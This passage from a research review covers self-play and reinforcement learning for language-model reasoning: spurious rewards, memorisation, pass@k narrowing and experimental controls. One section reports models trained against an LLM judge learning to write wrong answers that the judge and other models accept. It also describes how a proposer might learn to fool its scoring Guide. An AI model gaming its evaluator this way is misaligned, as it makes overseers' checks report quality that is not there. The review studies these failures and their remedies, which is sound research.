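| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Every anchored system scored higher than R-Zero, but sometimes by very little. On the larger model, SPICE led R-Zero by 1.7 points with its original scores and by 0.2 in the rerun, which used DARC's documents and prompts. On a third model, OctoThinker-8B, SPICE led by 3.2 points in the rerun. The benefit of documents therefore seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on which documents are used.

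R-Few's gains have more than one possible cause. Its questions stayed about the same length and remained varied, which supports the claim that human examples restrain the proposer. But the solver also trained directly on the human questions, and Yu and colleagues gave them extra weight. The paper doesn't compare R-Few with a solver trained on only the same 1% or 5% of the human data, so some of the improvement could come from having a few thousand reliable answers. Training the proposer also seems to matter, because without it the larger model's averages fell by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives smaller drops.

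DARC's comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the benefit of a fixed target either, because R-Zero also lacks documents and DARC's way of labelling answers. When Fan and colleagues replaced their trained proposer with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, the averages dropped by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. The documents helped less with labelling than one might expect. On questions where reading the document changed the result, the 4-billion-parameter base model did better with the document only 51% of the time, and 39% of the time when the document was long.

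Freezing the proposer worked in DARC but limited the solver's improvement in SPICE and in Bailey and colleagues' experiments. DARC prepares questions at three levels of difficulty in advance, which should delay the solver running out of useful ones, though it might still run out with longer training.

A fixed set of documents could also run out of new material. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that adding such a set isn't enough, because the loop falls back into repetition. SPICE picks passages at random from a fixed set and still improved over its 640 steps, so the limit may take longer than that to appear.

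### Can the proposer exploit the judge?

A Guide is also a model, and training against its scores may teach the proposer to write theorems that merely look good. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this problem when a model judged answers instead of tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

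The wrong answers also fooled other models. A judge from the Llama family accepted 48% of the wrong answers before self-play and 57% afterwards, while one from the Gemma family accepted 76% before and 92% afterwards. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the judge's acceptance rate no longer drifted away from the share of answers that were correct.

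These experiments used a response format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With normal reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

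The remedy doesn't transfer easily to judging tasks. A judge can solve a sum before looking at an answer, but it can't decide how relevant a theorem is before reading it. Systems for open-ended tasks face both problems. In *SCOPE* (2026), the judge writes a marking scheme from a document that the solver doesn't see. The judge can then check answers against something outside the loop, but it still has to decide how well each answer meets the scheme.

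The proposer showed no obvious sign of exploiting Bailey and colleagues' Guide in 200 rounds. The Guide's scores started high and stayed high, but they would also do so if the proposer had learned to fool it. The proposer's theorems had roughly the same length and share of "or" conclusions as the targets, which is more reassuring. However, the Guide's instructions penalise complex conclusions and give "or" clauses as an example, so these are the faults it was most likely to prevent.

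The researchers developed those instructions during a long trial run by reading the generated theorems for flaws and rewriting the prompt to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to make it follow the required format, which may also have passed on some of that model's judgement. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a rule against a known exploit for 200 rounds, but not that it would have noticed the exploit by itself.

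Pu and colleagues point out that the Guide affects only the reward, whereas a gate keeps bad tasks out of training. In Bailey and colleagues' method, the solver can still train on a theorem with a Guide score of zero if the theorem is hard enough and has a correct proof. A gate using the same judgement would stop that immediately, but it would also discard useful theorems that the Guide misjudged.

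Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide to give high scores to theorems that soon lead to a proof of their target. The Guide would then learn from whether Lean accepts proofs of the targets, which the proposer didn't write. But the solver trains on thousands of theorems in each round, so it would be hard to tell which ones made a proof possible.

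## How much of a benchmark gain comes from the experience?

Researchers judge every measure of quality by whether the experience it favours raises test scores. But a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the experience. The solver may learn to put its answers where the grading program looks for them, or to use a skill it already had more often. It may have seen the test problems and their solutions in *pretraining*, the first stage of training on a huge amount of text, so that later training only helps it recall them. Or it may improve because it was trained with more computation, in which case training on other tasks could have worked just as well.

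### Rewards that carried no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how large these effects can be. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, on ordinary mathematics problems, and varied only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
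|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Someone who trained this model on carefully scored tasks and saw a 20-point gain could easily have attributed the gain to the scores.

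The effect was much weaker on other models and on newer questions. Random rewards improved Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models only a little, or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Old skills, remembered answers and formatting

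Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and, unable to run it, predicted the output. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 95%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

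According to the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can favour one habit over another because of *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Once the probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%, only downward pushes count, and once it has fallen by that much, only upward ones do. Between these limits, random pushes cancel on average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can cross either. A token with a probability of 0.85 can cross only its lower limit, because its upper limit is 1.02, so any bias is upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

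Wu and colleagues think Qwen tends to answer MATH-500 problems from memory. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

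Memory can't be the whole explanation, because later work found similar gains without leaked problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic, starting from versions saved at different stages of its original training. For the version saved at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For the version saved just after the start of the next stage, which used more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though half of the eight runs produced most of that gain. At most later stages, the average gain from random rewards was below 10 points.

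Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the required answer format. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The best of 32 runs overstates the typical effect, but at least in that run, the gain did not come from the content of the training questions.

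The cause of the random-reward gains is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers the clipping bias too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. Mao and colleagues found that strength in this sense isn't a sufficient explanation either. When two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The accounts agree that much depends on the model's state before this training.

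It is easier to check how much of a gain comes from formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several the trained model scored below the starting model's official or standardised result. Better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the reported gains without any training.

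When the starting model already formats its answers well, little of the gain can come from better formatting. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Only 1.8% of its original answers were correct but in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%.

### Training on one problem

A collection that repeats one problem thousands of times has a Vendi Score of 1, the lowest possible. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on such a collection, made from a single geometry problem. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 different problems gave scores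 of 73.6% and 35.9%, respectively.

Much of this gain came from formatting. After training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, the model scored 72.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 35.0%. When training rewarded any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, the model scored 65.4% and averaged 29.2%. The format reward accounts for about 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version, putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised the average from 22.4% to 37.4% without training. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2%.

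The remaining gain is harder to explain. Within 100 steps, the solver was getting the geometry problem right almost every time, which left the problem with a learnability score close to zero. Yet more computing, without any new tasks, raised the solver's average test score by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The bonus for varied output that Wang and colleagues included in training seems to matter, since without it, training on the sail problem brought little further improvement after step 150.

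Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key for the sail problem, which was originally 12.8. Replacing it with 4, an answer the untrained model sometimes gives, lowered the final MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 57.0%. Replacing it with 929725 lowered the score only to 64.4%, about what the model reached with the variety bonus and no reward for answers. These results fit the idea that a solver's own mistakes make worse labels than wrong answers it never gives, which may help explain why wrong answers did so little harm in SOAR. However, they come from one problem and the best checkpoint of each run.

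Variety may still matter despite these results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long-form reasoning from a stronger model, gained 6.9 points from one problem, 9.4 from four, 10.5 from 16 and 11.7 from all 1,209. The Llama model in the study gained only 1.5 points from one problem and 2.3 from the full set. On Qwen2.5-Math, the gain from formatting and existing skills is so large that it is hard to measure what variety adds on a benchmark.

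### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Most papers report pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. With a large k, pass@k shows how wide a range of problems the solver can still reach. If its chance of success on a problem is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first and lowers it from 0.02 to 0 on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The model was already almost certain to solve the first problem within 256 attempts, so improving on it adds almost nothing to pass@256 to offset the loss of the second.

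*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the MATH collection for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The solver's success rate on its training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%.

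They then followed 976 problems from three tests, with 256 attempts at each before and after training. The starting model had solved 711 of them at least once. After training, the solver solved 38 new problems but no longer solved 152 that the starting model had, a net loss of 114, or 11.7% of the 976.

Some of these changes are due to luck, because a problem with one success in 256 attempts can easily have none the next time. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance is even greater for changes with stronger evidence behind them:

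| Successes in 256 attempts, before a loss or after a gain | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If the solver's ability on a problem had not changed, five successes would all come from a set of attempts chosen in advance, such as those made after training, only 3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues propose that training strengthens the correct solutions the solver samples, which are usually the ones it already produces most often. Other approaches become rarer, including some needed for other problems. If the solver succeeds even once in eight attempts at a problem, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 1, so further training on it can make the solver more reliable but can hardly widen the range of problems it can solve.

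When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the harder tests. A model trained with GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, but their update rule makes failed attempts less likely even when every attempt in the group fails. The starting model could already solve many of the problems occasionally, since eight attempts often miss a low solve rate. The result fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that hard problems preserve a solver's range better than easy ones. Chen and colleagues used one starting model and one run per method, so the exact numbers could differ with other models or runs.

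### Self-play against ordinary training

Self-play might avoid this narrowing, because the proposer keeps supplying new tasks. Chae, Alam and Rastogi examined this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models. On two coding tests and the AIME, the trained models did better than their starting models when given few attempts at each problem and worse when given many. The losses with many attempts were not statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that self-play preserves a model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They may be right, but on this measure they compared the self-play models only with their starting models, not with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the losses could still be real.

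They also measured *entropy*, which here means how unpredictable the model's next token is. Entropy fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the solver's attempts became more alike. It fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen, perhaps because the shared model then received fewer updates. The proposer's tasks became harder over time, and the trained solver wrote longer answers to them.

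Self-play left about 46% of the weights unchanged in the 7-billion-parameter model, a smaller share than in models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but a larger share than in models trained to imitate written solutions. The comparison used published models that also differed in their training data and length of training, so self-play may not be the cause.

Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't find solutions to which the starting model gives no probability. This is mathematically correct but excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. In practice, the solver can't reinforce a correct solution it never samples, but easier tasks can raise the chance of sampling one, as SOAR and *GASP* try to do.

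### Controls for a sound test

To test a measure of quality, a researcher could use it to choose one set of generated tasks, train solvers on that set and on several others, and compare the results. Each control removes a different rival cause:

| Control | Rival cause it removes |
|---|---|
| Fresh solver for each finished set | Earlier training in the self-play loop |
| Equal computing | Extra attempts, updates or scoring |
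| Human-written comparison set | Benefits of practice that existing problems would also provide |
| Random-task comparison set | Formatting and old skills that any similar tasks would bring out |
| Several seeds | Luck in a single run |
| More than one base model | Habits or memories peculiar to one model |
| Unseen target tasks | Test problems seen in pretraining |
| Long run | Quick early gains that later fade |

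The fresh solvers should all be copies of the same starting model, as in SOAR's tests, because different models with the same test score can gain very different amounts from training. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% before training, but when trained with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Tasks written late in self-play may also be too hard for the original model, so it helps to repeat the test with copies of a later solver.

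A comparison at equal compute has to count the compute used to write, score and reject tasks, because a method that discards nine tasks in ten still uses compute on all ten. The limit on answer length should also be the same in every test, since a solver that has learned to write longer answers uses more compute per answer.

The random tasks should come from the same proposer and match the selected tasks in subject, length and answer format, so that the only difference is the selection by score. If they work as well as the selected tasks, the score contributed nothing, however large the total gain. If the selected tasks do better, the score was useful, even if they only brought out an old skill more effectively. Comparison with the human-written set serves a more practical purpose, which is to show whether generating tasks was worthwhile, but that set should be checked for overlap with the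 test.

The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a further comparison with uninformative rewards. Training on the selected tasks with random rewards would show how much of the gain needs correct feedback. This run can't replace the one on randomly chosen tasks, because it tests the reward, not the choice of tasks.

Several seeds are essential because four of eight runs with identical set-ups can gain more than 45 points while the rest gain far less. Duan found that 57% to 67% of the variation in how much a run improved on different problems was specific to that run, after allowing for sampling error in the tests. With three runs of each kind, a difference has to be about three times the usual spread between runs for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

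The base models should come from different families, because two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math share much of their pretraining and have probably memorised many of the same problems. New competitions are good target tasks, but they have few questions, so a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Programs can generate thousands of unseen problems, but these are usually less varied, so a sound test would include both kinds of problem.

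Researchers should report pass@1 and pass@k throughout a long run. After two passes, Chen and colleagues' solver solved 70 problems that its starting model never had, but by the twentieth pass it solved only 38 such problems. In Bailey and colleagues' work, the clearest change in the proposer's theorems also came late, only after millions of generations.

These controls require modest compute by the standards of the field. Two base models, four training conditions (selected tasks, random tasks, human-written tasks and random rewards) and five seeds make 40 runs. SOAR used 96 GPU-hours to train one fresh solver. At that rate, the 40 runs would take 3,840 GPU-hours, roughly as much as two to three full runs of SOAR. Larger models and longer runs would take more.
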